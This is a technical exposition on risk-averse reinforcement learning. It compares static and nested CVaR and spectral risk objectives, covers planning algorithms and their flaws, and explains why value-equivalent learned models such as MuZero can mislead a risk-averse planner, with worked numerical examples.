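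How much this reduces performance varies in practice. Moghimi and Ku compared the approaches on simulated trading in an asset whose price tends to return to its average. At level 0.5, two methods that optimized CVaR of the whole return reached 0.27 and 0.28, while re-evaluation reached 0.14. At level 0.2, re-evaluation did slightly better on its own measure, with −0.17 against −0.21 and −0.27, though its mean return was lower. Errors introduced by training can outweigh the advantage of optimizing the right objective.

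### Static and nested objectives

A static objective applies the risk measure once, to the whole return as seen from the start. A nested objective applies it at every step to the next reward plus the value of what follows:

V(s) = max over a of ρ(R + γV(S′) | s, a).

This is the Bellman equation for the best policy, with ρ in place of the expectation. It is still an ordinary recursion, and its solution gives a stationary policy.

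In the two-stage example at level 0.75, the nested calculation starts with the gamble, which is worth 1/3 in both cases. The two coin results are then worth −3.67 and 0.33, and their CVaR is −2.33. Gambling only when behind has a lower nested value, −2.44, so the nested agent plans from the outset to gamble every time and keeps to that plan. This consistency leaves it with a static score of −2.33, although −2 was available.

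Over many steps, the CVaR of the total reward and nested CVaR can give very different values. Take 100 fair coin flips that each pay +1 or −1. The total has a standard deviation of 10, and its CVaR at 0.5, the mean of its worst half, is about −8. Nested CVaR at 0.5 values the last flip at −1, its worst result, and adds −1 for each earlier flip, so the value at the start is −100. The total is that low only if all 100 flips lose, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

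In the worst-case reading, static CVaR at level 0.5 lets an adversary up to double the probability of any complete run. Nested CVaR lets the adversary double it at every flip, which over 100 flips is enough to make the worst run certain. In general, nested CVaR at level α over T steps lets the adversary multiply a run's probability by up to 1/αᵀ.

The nested value therefore depends on how finely one divides time. If the agent applies CVaR to blocks of flips rather than to single flips, the same 100 flips get these values:

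| Evaluations | Flips in each block | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (static) | 100 | −8.0 |
| 2 | 50 | −11.2 |
| 10 | 10 | −24.6 |
| 100 (fully nested) | 1 | −100 |

*Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) raises this problem for traders who adjust a position to offset financial risk. The nested value of a strategy depends on how many times the trader adjusts the position, and the paper keeps the static objective.

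Nested CVaR can assign a negative value to a process that is very likely to produce a large gain. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which each step yields +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At level 0.15, nested CVaR values each step at −1/3, so it values 100 steps at about −33. The total return over those steps has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 6, and its static CVaR at the same level is about 71. In another example from the paper, the agent loses 5 only if four successive moves all occur, each with probability 0.1. Nested CVaR at level 0.1 treats all four as certain, so the agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5.

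However, nesting does not always make an agent more cautious. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes three steps, and each step has a 5 percent chance of ending the run early. The agent misses the reward in 14 percent of runs, so the worst tenth of runs all return 0, and static CVaR at 0.1 is 0. Nested CVaR at the same level raises the chance of ending early from 5 to 50 percent at each step, so its value is 0.5³ = 0.125. A designer therefore can't treat a nested score as a lower bound on the static one.

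Very few risk measures avoid the conflict altogether. Shapiro and Li (2026) note in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that a static measure can equal a nesting of coherent, law-invariant measures only if it is the mean or the worst case. Exponential utility also avoids the conflict when there is no discounting, but it isn't coherent. With a coefficient of 1, the 100 flips have a value of −43 under exponential utility whether it is applied once or a hundred times.

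Even this match fails when rewards are discounted. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, so the exact recursion for the static value must also multiply the risk coefficient by γᵗ. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) shows that a nested version with a constant coefficient is more cautious, and that the worst-case bound on the gap between the two grows with the horizon.

### Choosing between them

The main argument for a static objective is that its value has a plain meaning. A CVaR of −8 at level 0.5 means that the worst half of runs average −8, and one can check this by running the policy many times. A nested value of −24.6 from ten evaluations has no comparable description. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) also describes static measures as easy to interpret, and nested ones as ensuring time consistency but hard to interpret.

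The nested objective is easier to compute, because the agent needs no record of past rewards and one calculation gives a policy for every starting state. It also suits an agent that replans from its current state without regard to its history, because the new plan will agree with the old one. An agent with a static objective has to carry its original target and accumulated reward into any later replanning. Halfway through a bad run, it may also take risks that the chosen risk level seemed to rule out, as in the bottom row of the grid.

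Nested objectives don't always guarantee consistency, however. At level 0.5 in the two-stage example, the nested value from the start is −4 whether or not the agent plans to gamble after a 0. A plan to gamble is therefore optimal when judged from the start, but after a 0 the gamble is worth −1, so the agent should decline it. The recursion avoids this problem by choosing the best action in every state. Moghimi and Ku point out that a spectrum with some weight on the mean removes such ties.

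Time consistency is also weak evidence that a policy is good, because it depends on how the agent evaluates later decisions. Shapiro and Li show that, under mild conditions, any policy that no other policy uniformly beats is time-consistent for some choice of later risk measures.

The static objective is the natural choice for a designer who cares about the outcomes of complete runs, and transfer loss is defined in static terms. A nested objective makes more sense when the risk at each intermediate stage matters in its own right, or when nothing can hold the agent to its original plan.

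### How the risk level shifts along a run

Letting the risk level change along the way can make a static plan consistent with later decisions. Static CVaR at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of all runs. Once the agent reaches a particular state with a particular reward, the implied risk level is the fraction of runs continuing from there that belong to this worst group.

In the two-stage example at α = 0.75, the best policy returns −5 or −1 in runs that begin with −4, and 0 in runs that begin with 0. The worst 75 percent of runs include all those that begin with −4, so the implied level there is 1. Half of the runs that begin with 0 make up the rest, so the implied level there is ½. At level 1, the gamble is worth its mean of +1, so the agent takes it. At level ½, the gamble is worth −1, so the agent declines it, as planned.

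The boundaries between the regimes follow from the same calculation. The implied level after −4 is 2α, capped at 1, and after 0 it is 2α − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The gamble is worth taking when the level is above 2/3, which happens after −4 when α > 1/3 and after 0 when α > 5/6.

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a general result of this kind for static CVaR but describes the sequence of levels as non-trivial to derive. Moghimi and Ku show how to compute the levels from the return distributions that a distributional method has learned. Let λ be the α-quantile of the return from the start, s the discounted reward collected so far and c the cumulative discount. For continuous distributions, the implied level is the probability that the remaining return is at most (λ − s)/c. When several runs have a return of exactly λ, each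 state gets a proportional share of those that belong in the tail.

For a mixture of CVaRs, both the levels and their weights change. Moghimi and Ku give an example with a fixed policy, a discount factor of ½ and a risk measure that puts weight 0.7 on CVaR at level 0.4 and weight 0.3 on CVaR at level 0.8. The agent first earns 2. With probability 0.6 it then reaches a poorer state, where the remaining return is 6, 12 or 14 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Otherwise it reaches a richer state, where the remaining return is 8, 10 or 16 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

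The lowest possible total is 2 + ½ × 6 = 5, with probability 0.3, and the next lowest is 2 + ½ × 8 = 6, with probability 0.16. The worst 40 percent of runs therefore consist of all the runs that return 5 and a further 0.1 of probability from those that return 6. The poorer state contributes 0.3 of its 0.6, an implied level of 0.5, and the richer state contributes 0.1 of its 0.4, an implied level of 0.25. Repeating this for the worst 80 percent gives the other column of levels:

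| State | Level 0.4 becomes | Level 0.8 becomes | New weights | Value of remaining return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 6.73 |
| Richer | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 8.32 |

The new weights depend on how much each level has risen or fallen. In the poorer state the levels are 1.25 and 1.083 times their starting values. Multiplying the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3 by these factors gives 0.875 and 0.325, which add up to 1.2. Dividing by 1.2 gives the weights in the table. The factor of 1.2 also raises the state's probability from 0.6 to 0.72, and a factor of 0.7 lowers that of the richer state from 0.4 to 0.28. The value from the start is then

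2 + ½ × (0.72 × 6.73 + 0.28 × 8.32) = 5.59,

the same as the risk measure gives when applied directly to the six possible returns.

The agent is less risk-averse in the poorer state at both levels. Good luck makes it more risk-averse. On another grid, with a lava pit along the bottom, Gagne and Dayan found that a static CVaR agent takes a riskier route at first and keeps further from the pit once it has survived the early stretch. They call this an inverted "house money" effect, since the usual effect is that gamblers bet more freely with their winnings.

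The implied level depends on future prospects as well as past rewards. In one of Moghimi and Ku's trading runs, the agent optimizes CVaR at level 0.5. An early gain lowers the implied level to 0.168, and the cost of a large purchase raises it to 0.355. The agent then spends a little more, but the level falls to 0.083 because the price of its holdings rises. When the price falls, the level climbs as high as 0.819, and it ends at 0 once the total is safely above the original median.

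These levels describe a policy that is already known. Choosing the best action for each combination of state and level does not always find the best policy, because the implied levels depend on the policy. It would work in the two-stage example, where the rule "gamble above 2/3" is right everywhere. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) analyses a process in which it fails. The agent reaches one of two states with equal probability, and the starting level is 0.5. A planner that tracks levels keeps the level at 0.5 in both states and picks an action for that level. But with that action, all the worst runs pass through one state, so the implied level there is 1 rather than 0.5, and at level 1 the planner would pick a different action. The planner therefore overstates the value of its policy, and a better policy exists.

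In the same process, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to an implied level of 0.5 in one state under their respective optimal policies, but each starting level requires a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the current level therefore cannot be optimal for all three, so Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting level of interest.

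## Computing the optimal policy when the model is correct

Suppose for now that the agent knows the true transition probabilities and rewards, so any loss comes from the planning method. Planning for a static objective is hard because the value of an action in one state depends on what the agent does in other states. Bäuerle and Ott avoid this difficulty for CVaR by fixing one number in advance, solving an ordinary decision process, and then searching over values of that number.

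### Searching over targets

Under the utility reading described earlier, the CVaR of a return Z at level α is the largest value of

b − E[(b − Z)⁺]/α

over all targets b. Here (b − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which Z falls below b, or zero if Z reaches b. The best policy maximizes this expression over policies as well. Two maximizations can trade places without changing the result, so

best CVaR = max over b of { b − (1/α) × min over policies of E[(b − Z)⁺] }.

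For a fixed b, the inner problem is to minimize an ordinary expectation. The shortfall depends on the whole run, but the agent only has to remember one number about the past, its remaining target (b − s)/c, where s is the discounted reward collected so far and c is the current discount. The final shortfall is c times the amount by which the remaining return falls below this target. The target starts at b, and after each reward r, the agent subtracts r from it and divides the result by γ.

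Write x for the state and W(x, b) for the smallest expected shortfall the agent can achieve from x with remaining target b. Then

W(x, b) = min over a of γE[W(X′, (b − R)/γ)].

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that this kind of update is a contraction with factor γ, so value iteration works here as it does for the mean. The whole method has four steps:

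1. Compute W for every state and every remaining target.
2. For each possible starting target b, compute b − W(x₀, b)/α, where x₀ is the starting state.
3. Choose the b with the highest result.
4. Start with that target, take the minimizing action at each step, and update the target after each reward.

In the two-stage gamble (−4 or 0 on a coin toss, then a certain 0 or a bet on +3 or −1), a starting target of 0 becomes 4 after −4 and stays at 0 otherwise. As calculated earlier, the agent then gambles only when behind, with an average shortfall of 3 after −4 and none after 0. Its expected shortfall is 1.5. Other targets give other policies:

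| Starting target | After −4 | After 0 | Expected shortfall | Value at α = 0.5 | Value at α = 0.75 | Value at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | gamble | either | 1 | −3 | −2.33 | −2.11 |
| 0 | gamble | decline | 1.5 | −3 | −2 | −1.67 |
| 1 | gamble | either | 2.5 | −4 | −2.33 | −1.78 |
| 3 | gamble | gamble | 4 | −5 | −2.33 | −1.44 |

At level 0.75 the best target is 0, which gives the policy that gambles only when behind and its CVaR of −2.

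The expected shortfalls don't depend on α, so once the agent has computed W, it can find the best policy for any other level by choosing a different starting target. At level 0.9, for example, it starts with a target of 3 and always gambles. Godbout and Durand describe reward-tracking methods as limited to one starting level. This is true of methods that train around a single target, but not of methods that compute a complete table of W.

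The search over the target b has to cover the whole range. At level 0.75, every target from 1 to 3 gives exactly −2.33, so a search that only moves uphill could stop on this plateau and miss the peak at 0. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if all returns lie between −B and B, the search can stay in that interval. Moving the target by δ changes the value by at most δ or δ(1/α − 1), whichever is larger. At α = 0.05, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 therefore comes within about 0.1 of the best value.

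The agent divides by γ at every step, so the remaining target can drift outside any fixed range during a run. The cases outside the range are easy to handle, although critics have called the method impractical because of this drift. If the remaining target is above every return the agent can still get, each extra unit of return reduces the shortfall by one unit, so the agent should maximize the mean return. If the target is below every possible return, the shortfall is zero whatever the agent does.

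Some problems don't need the extra variable. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) considers an agent that receives a single payment when it stops, such as an investor deciding when to exercise an option. The agent has no earlier rewards to keep track of, so some optimal rule depends only on the current state and the time.

### From one target to a function

Bäuerle and Glauner extended the method to every bounded spectrum. The concave function h from the utility reading takes the place of the target. For a fixed h, the agent maximizes the expected utility E[h(Z)], since the other term in the formula does not depend on the policy. It now has to track both the collected reward s and the discount c, because a general h doesn't allow the rescaling that reduced them to one number. The Bellman equation is

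J(x, s, c) = max over a of E[J(X′, s + cR, γc)],

and J equals h(s) when the run ends. With an infinite horizon there is no last step, but an optimal policy that is stationary in x, s and c still exists.

In the two-stage gamble under the dual-power spectrum with ν = 3, the h for the best policy assigns utilities of −8.63, −6.94, −1.88 and −1.13 to total returns of −5, −4, −1 and 0, and is flat above 0. After a return of −4, gambling has a higher expected utility than declining (−5.25 versus −6.94). After a return of 0, it has a lower one (−1.50 versus −1.13). The agent therefore gambles only when behind, and its average utility of −3.19 equals its spectral score.

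Bäuerle and Glauner proved that an optimal policy exists under fairly mild conditions. They assume that rewards are bounded above and take the higher value wherever they jump, that the set of available actions is compact and varies regularly with the state, and that the next state depends continuously on the current state and action. A finite process with bounded rewards satisfies these conditions. They also assume that the spectrum is bounded, which excludes the proportional hazard spectrum, whose weights grow without limit towards the worst quantile. With a bounded spectrum, no useful h is steeper than φ(0), so the set of candidates for h is compact. A best candidate then exists by the same kind of argument that gives a continuous function a maximum on a closed interval.

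Finding the best h is much harder than finding the best target. Bäuerle and Glauner approximate h by line segments joining m evenly spaced points. If the returns span a range of length L, the error in the optimal value is at most 2φ(0)L/(m − 1). For returns between 0 and 10 and the dual-power spectrum with ν = 2, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with this bound requires 401 points. The planner must then search over 401 numbers and solve a decision process to score each candidate. The objective isn't concave in these numbers, so Bäuerle and Glauner suggest global methods such as simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local peak.

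The search is far smaller for some spectra. A mixture of finitely many CVaRs needs one target for each level below 1, and the mean needs none. The half-and-half mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.2 therefore requires a search over a single number, as CVaR does. A smooth spectrum mixes infinitely many levels, so its search cannot be reduced in this way.

*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same two-level structure for a class of static risk measures that involve an optimization over a parameter. Bäuerle and Glauner applied their version to an insurer that decides every year which claims to pass on to a reinsurer. If the reinsurer charges the expected claims plus a fixed percentage, the best contracts are stop-loss contracts, under which the insurer pays up to a limit and the reinsurer pays the rest.

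### Alternating between the policy and h

Moghimi and Ku avoid the search over h with an algorithm called QR-SRM, which alternates between two easier problems, finding the best h for the current policy and finding the best policy for that h. The best h has slope φ(F(z)) at z, where F is the distribution function of the current policy's return. The best policy for a given h solves the Bellman equation above.

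The score can never fall from one round to the next if the agent solves both problems exactly. Let J(π, h) be the value of policy π under a fixed h, including the term that depends only on h. The spectral score ρ(π) is the maximum of J(π, h) over h. If h is the best function for the old policy, then

ρ(new policy) ≥ J(new policy, h) ≥ J(old policy, h) = ρ(old policy).

The first inequality holds because any fixed h gives a lower bound on the score, and the second because the new policy is the best one for h. Moghimi and Ku prove that the values J rise monotonically and bound the objective from below. They also prove that after k rounds of updates in the inner problem, the greedy policy is within φ(0)γᵏ⁺¹G_max of the best policy for the current h, where G_max is the highest possible return. For CVaR at 0.2, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a hundred rounds reduce this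 bound to about 0.001.

The argument only requires the new policy to be better for h than the old one, not the best. *Distributional Deep Hedging* therefore fixes h at the current policy and can use any risk-neutral learning method to improve that policy, without first solving the inner problem.

Although the score never falls, it can stop rising before it reaches its maximum. In the two-stage gamble with ν = 3, the alternation gets stuck at each of the four policies. Suppose the agent starts by never gambling. Its returns are −4 and 0, so h has slope 3 below −4, slope 0.75 between −4 and 0, and slope 0 above 0. After −4, the gamble loses 3 units of utility half the time and gains 2.25 the other half, so the agent declines. After 0, it loses 0.75 or gains nothing, so the agent declines again. The policy therefore stays the same, with a score of −3.5, although another policy scores −3.19.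 An agent that starts by always gambling stays at −3.25. Starting with an h that has a single bend at 0 leads to the best policy at once, so the result depends on the starting point.

Moghimi and Ku acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find a global optimum. For CVaR, the full search over targets does guarantee one. In principle, a similar search would work for other spectra if the state included every quantile needed to define h, but they judge that this would take too much computation. Running the alternation from several starting points is an easy precaution, but it would not prove that the result is globally optimal.

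For larger problems, QR-SRM trains a neural network that takes the state, the collected reward and the discount as inputs and outputs N quantiles of the remaining return for each action. Training differs from that of QR-DQN, a standard risk-neutral method, only in using the collected reward and the discount as inputs and in how the agent picks actions. The agent passes each quantile through a function h that also has N pieces, so choosing among A actions takes on the order of AN² operations, compared with AN for QR-DQN.

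QR-SRM also needs a finite list of actions because it compares every action in turn. In their later actor-critic paper, Moghimi and Ku train a separate policy, which can handle continuous actions. They prove that for a fixed h the policy converges to the best one for that h, provided the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof doesn't rule out getting stuck when h changes.

### Results in trading and Lunar Lander

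Moghimi and Ku tested QR-SRM on three simulated tasks, which it learned by trial and error. In the simplest, the agent holds an option to sell an asset and decides when to exercise it. They trained policies for CVaR at levels 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and each scored highest at the level it was trained for. The more cautious policies exercised the option sooner.

The second task is the ten-step trading simulation described earlier. The table gives average scores and standard deviations across training runs with different random seeds. "Half-and-half" is the equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.2.

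| Method and training objective | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 | Half-and-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, mean | 1.40 ± 0.09 | −0.24 ± 0.17 | −1.76 ± 0.27 | −0.18 ± 0.16 |
| QR-SRM, mean | 1.43 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.04 | −1.36 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR at 0.5 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | −0.44 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR at 0.2 | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | −0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.02 |
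| QR-SRM, half-and-half | 1.11 ± 0.08 | 0.26 ± 0.04 | −0.68 ± 0.19 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Single target, CVaR at 0.2 | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.03 | −0.27 ± 0.03 | 0.19 ± 0.02 |

Changing QR-SRM's objective from the mean to CVaR at 0.2 lowers its mean return by 0.87 and raises its tail return by 1.15. Both changes are many times larger than the spreads. QR-SRM also performs about as well as the method that tracks a single target, which has the stronger theoretical guarantee, so getting stuck was not a visible problem in this task. Finer differences between objectives are harder to see. On the half-and-half measure, for example, a policy trained with an exponential spectrum scored 0.23 ± 0.03, slightly above the policy trained for that measure.

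The third task is Lunar Lander, in which the agent has to land a small craft in random wind by firing its engines. The agent loses 100 points for a crash and earns 100 for a safe landing.

| Method and training objective | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 | Half-and-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, mean | 32.7 ± 9.0 | 3.8 ± 13.7 | −24.8 ± 23.4 | 4.2 ± 16.0 |
| QR-SRM, mean | 27.4 ± 12.9 | 10.2 ± 14.1 | −8.1 ± 17.4 | 9.8 ± 14.8 |
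| QR-SRM, CVaR at 0.2 | 22.3 ± 12.7 | 3.4 ± 13.1 | −13.5 ± 14.5 | 4.6 ± 13.5 |
| QR-SRM, half-and-half | 31.7 ± 11.2 | 14.2 ± 13.5 | −2.9 ± 20.6 | 14.6 ± 15.2 |
| Single target, CVaR at 0.2 | 11.9 ± 6.7 | −4.8 ± 6.2 | −19.1 ± 4.2 | −3.5 ± 5.3 |

Training for CVaR at 0.2 gave a worse CVaR at 0.2 than training for the mixture or even training QR-SRM for the mean. Moghimi and Ku attribute this mainly to "blindness to success", a term from Greenberg and colleagues. Suppose a change to a policy cuts its crash rate from 50 to 30 percent. The worst fifth of runs are still all crashes, so CVaR at 0.2 barely changes, and training for it does little to reinforce the improvement. Including the mean in the objective avoids this problem.

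The explanation is plausible, but the Lunar Lander figures are weak evidence for it. The mixture leads training for CVaR by 10.7 points on CVaR at 0.2. With five seeds and spreads of 20.6 and 14.5, the standard error of that difference is about 11.

A related difficulty is that the agent learns its final shortfall only at the end of a run, so most steps give it no signal. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs* mentions two common remedies, capping rewards by hand and designing a schedule for the risk level, and proposes spreading the signal over the run instead. For instance, the penalty at each step can be the change in the agent's current shortfall. These penalties add up to the final shortfall minus the starting one. Since the starting shortfall is the same for every policy, the ranking of policies stays the same.

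### Why applying CVaR at every step optimizes neither objective

Moghimi and Ku's comparison also included re-evaluation, which applies CVaR afresh at every step. Its results on Lunar Lander varied the most. When trained at level 0.2, it scored −18.8 ± 31.7 on CVaR at 0.2. Better training also cannot fix the mismatch between how the agent chooses actions and how it evaluates their consequences. The agent ignores its original target and the rewards it has collected, which a static agent should take into account when judging each action. It also passes back the whole return distribution from each state, whereas a nested agent should pass back a single risk-adjusted value.

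An extra option in the two-stage gamble makes the conflict visible. Before the coin toss, let the agent leave with a certain −2.5, and set the level to 0.7:

| Agent | Decision at the start | Later gambles | Static score | Nested score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | stay | only after −4 | −2.14 | −2.76 |
| Nested | leave | none | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| CVaR at every step | stay | always | −2.43 | −2.71 |

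The CVaR of the gamble is 0.14 after either result of the coin, so the third agent always gambles. Always gambling has a static CVaR of −2.43, better than the −2.5 from leaving, so the agent stays. It should have declined the gamble after a 0 according to the static measure, and left at the start according to the nested measure.

### Tracking a risk level instead of the reward

In 2015, Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone proposed another approach, which keeps the static objective but has the agent track its current risk level instead of its collected reward. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid works for every problem, whereas the range of rewards varies between problems. The method also seemed to give the best policies for all starting risk levels at once. Many later algorithms adopted it, and researchers used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

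Chow and colleagues started from a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy. As in the worst-case reading, an adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor of at most 1/α, and the risk level in that state becomes α times that factor. The adversary chooses the factors to minimize the average, under the new probabilities, of each next state's CVaR at its new level, and this minimum is the policy's CVaR. They turned this formula into a planning method by choosing the best action separately for every state and level.

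Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this last step is wrong. In their example the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and α is 0.5. State B pays 10. In state A the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The adversary can double either starting probability, so it can give A any probability q between 0 and 1. The risk level in A is then also q. The table shows the resulting averages for each choice in A:

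| q | Gamble in A | Take 0 in A | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all q | −14 | 0 | 4 |

A real agent has to commit to a policy before the adversary chooses q. The gamble then has a CVaR of −14 and the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0, so the best possible score is 0. The risk-level method instead lets the agent choose after seeing q, which gives a value of 4, the lowest entry in the last column. In the method's calculation, the adversary avoids putting all the probability on A because the agent would respond by gambling for an average of 40.

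The maximum of the minima is never above the minimum of the maxima, but it can be smaller. Chow and colleagues had assumed that the two are equal. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, since the table involves no grid. The resulting policy can also be bad. At q = 0.6 the two actions tie, and if the planner breaks the tie in favour of the gamble, it predicts 4 but gets −14.

Searching over targets doesn't have this problem because it exchanges two maximizations. Planning by risk level works for value at risk, the plain quantile, for the same reason. Hau and colleagues show that its risk-level formula contains a maximum where the CVaR formula has a minimum.

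The formula for CVaR also holds for evaluating a fixed policy, where there is no choice of action to move. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the error went unnoticed. Godbout and Durand add that the policy's actions must not depend on the risk level. If they do, the calculated value can be higher than the true CVaR, though never lower. The value is exact only if every partial run can be assigned a risk level such that the levels match the adversary's worst choice over complete runs, the average level over the next states equals the current level, and the policy takes the actions in question at those levels. These conditions conflict in the process described earlier, where the planner assumes a level of 0.5 but the worst runs imply a level of 1.

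That process is a version of Hau and colleagues' example with a third action in A, and it is also the one where no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting level. Using the remaining target instead avoids this problem, because the best action for a given state and remaining target does not depend on the starting level.

The risk-level method can still serve as a check on other planners. Letting the agent respond to the adversary can only raise the calculated value, so an exact calculation gives an upper bound on the CVaR of any policy. If another method finds a policy whose true CVaR equals this bound, that policy is optimal. If the policy falls short, as every policy does in Hau and colleagues' example, the difference is the most by which another policy could improve on it.

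## Why a model with correct average returns can mislead a risk-averse planner

The planning methods above find a good policy for the process they are given. In practice that process is a learned model, which cannot get everything right. Many researchers therefore fit only the parts of the environment that affect decisions, and they usually judge what matters by its effect on the average return. A model can predict average returns perfectly and still lead a risk-averse planner to a very bad policy.

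### Spending a model's capacity on decisions

Maximum likelihood trains a model to predict every outcome, whether or not the outcome matters to the agent. If the model class is too small to contain the true process, any model in it will have errors, and maximum likelihood may leave them in the outcomes that matter to the agent.

Suppose an action leads to a left room, a right room or a pit. Either room is worth 10 to the agent and the pit is worth 0. The model class offers only two candidates:

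| | Left | Right | Pit | Average log-likelihood | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True process | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.95 | 9 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −1.65 | 9 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.99 | 8 |

Maximum likelihood selects candidate 2 because candidate 1 badly mispredicts which room the agent enters. That error is harmless because the rooms are equally good, but candidate 2 predicts twice the true risk of the pit. If another action is worth a certain 8.5, an agent using candidate 2 will take it and lose 0.5.

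In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) proved that, in general, the maximum-likelihood model may give wrong values even when the model class contains a model that gives the right ones. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should consider how it will use the model when fitting it.

Decision-aware model learning is the general name for this approach. An early version is the value-aware model learning of Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), which, as Kastner and colleagues describe it, weights model errors by their effect on potential value functions. For a value function V, the error at a state and action is

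| E[V(S′)] in the model − E[V(S′)] in the true environment |.

Candidate 1 has an error of 0 and candidate 2 has an error of 1, so this criterion reverses the choice. The agent doesn't know V in advance, so the method has to consider a set of possible value functions.

### Value equivalence

For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator computes E[R + γv(S′)] for every state, with π choosing the action. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if their Bellman operators give the same results for every policy and function in those sets. Adding policies or functions can rule out more models. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a model with the true transition probabilities and the true mean rewards is value equivalent to the real environment.

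That is more than a planner needs, since most functions of the state are not the value of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore drops the arbitrary functions and requires only that each policy have the same expected return in the model as in the environment. Here, "value-equivalent" has this meaning, applied to all stationary policies.

The three-state example from the beginning shows how much a model can differ from the true process and still meet the weaker requirement. With γ = ½ and p = 0.8, the first action leads to the good state with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.2. In an alternative model, both actions always lead to the bad state, but the first gives an immediate reward of 0.4 and the second gives 0.1. In both processes, always taking the first action has value 0.53 and always taking the second has value 0.13.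 The values also agree for every stationary policy that mixes the two, so the model is value-equivalent.

The model's average returns are correct because the good state is worth exactly 1 more than the bad state under every policy, so the model can include the average advantage in the immediate reward. The model would fail the stricter test with arbitrary functions. For example, with a function that assigns 10 to the good state and 0 to the bad one, the first action gives 4 in the true environment and 0.4 in the model.

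For an agent that maximizes the mean, any value-equivalent model is good enough. Let π̃ be optimal in the model and π be any other stationary policy. Then, from every state,

true value of π = model value of π ≤ model value of π̃ = true value of π̃.

So π̃ is optimal in the true environment too. Grimm and colleagues add that the model only has to match the environment for policies that pick one fixed action in each state, since one of these is always optimal for the mean. They also argue that, without further information, it isn't safe to leave out any of these policies, because the omitted one might be the only optimal policy and the model might undervalue it.

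A value-equivalent model can also ignore parts of the state that never affect the return, such as the background of an image. Errors in predicting the background, however large, don't change the plan.

### MuZero

The best-known system built on a model of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given the rules. One neural network turns observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts the value of a hidden state and suggests actions. MuZero searches through possible action sequences inside this learned model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training requires the model only to predict rewards, values and improved policies, not to reconstruct observations perfectly.

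Grimm and colleagues connected MuZero's training to proper value equivalence. Their loss applies the model's Bellman operator k times to a policy's true value function and measures how much the result differs from the original. If the loss is zero, repeating the process changes nothing, and because repeated application always converges to the policy's value in the model, the true and model values must be equal. Under mild assumptions, minimizing MuZero's loss minimizes an upper bound on this loss. A modification based on this connection gave a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

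The agent doesn't know the true value function during training, but it can use an estimate v instead. If v is off by at most e, the loss for that policy is at most (γᵏ + γⁿ)e plus the gap between the results of applying the true operator n times to v and the model's operator k times to v. The first term shrinks as the estimate improves, and the agent can reduce the second by fitting the model.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's loss and others in its family, as researchers normally use them, do not always recover the correct model and value function. Such a loss can be lower for a model without randomness than for the correct model. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the loss is the squared difference between its value and the value of a next state sampled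 from the model. A model with the true probabilities draws its sample independently, so it is right half the time and off by 10 the other half, for an average loss of 50. A model that always produces a state worth 5 has a loss of 25.

Voelcker and colleagues found that deterministic models can be sufficient to predict expected returns accurately, although calibrated stochastic models still have an advantage. But if neither the transitions nor the rewards in a model are random, a deterministic policy has only one possible return. Every spectral risk measure of that return, including CVaR at any level, equals its mean, so a risk-averse agent plans as if it were risk-neutral, whatever spectrum the designer has chosen.

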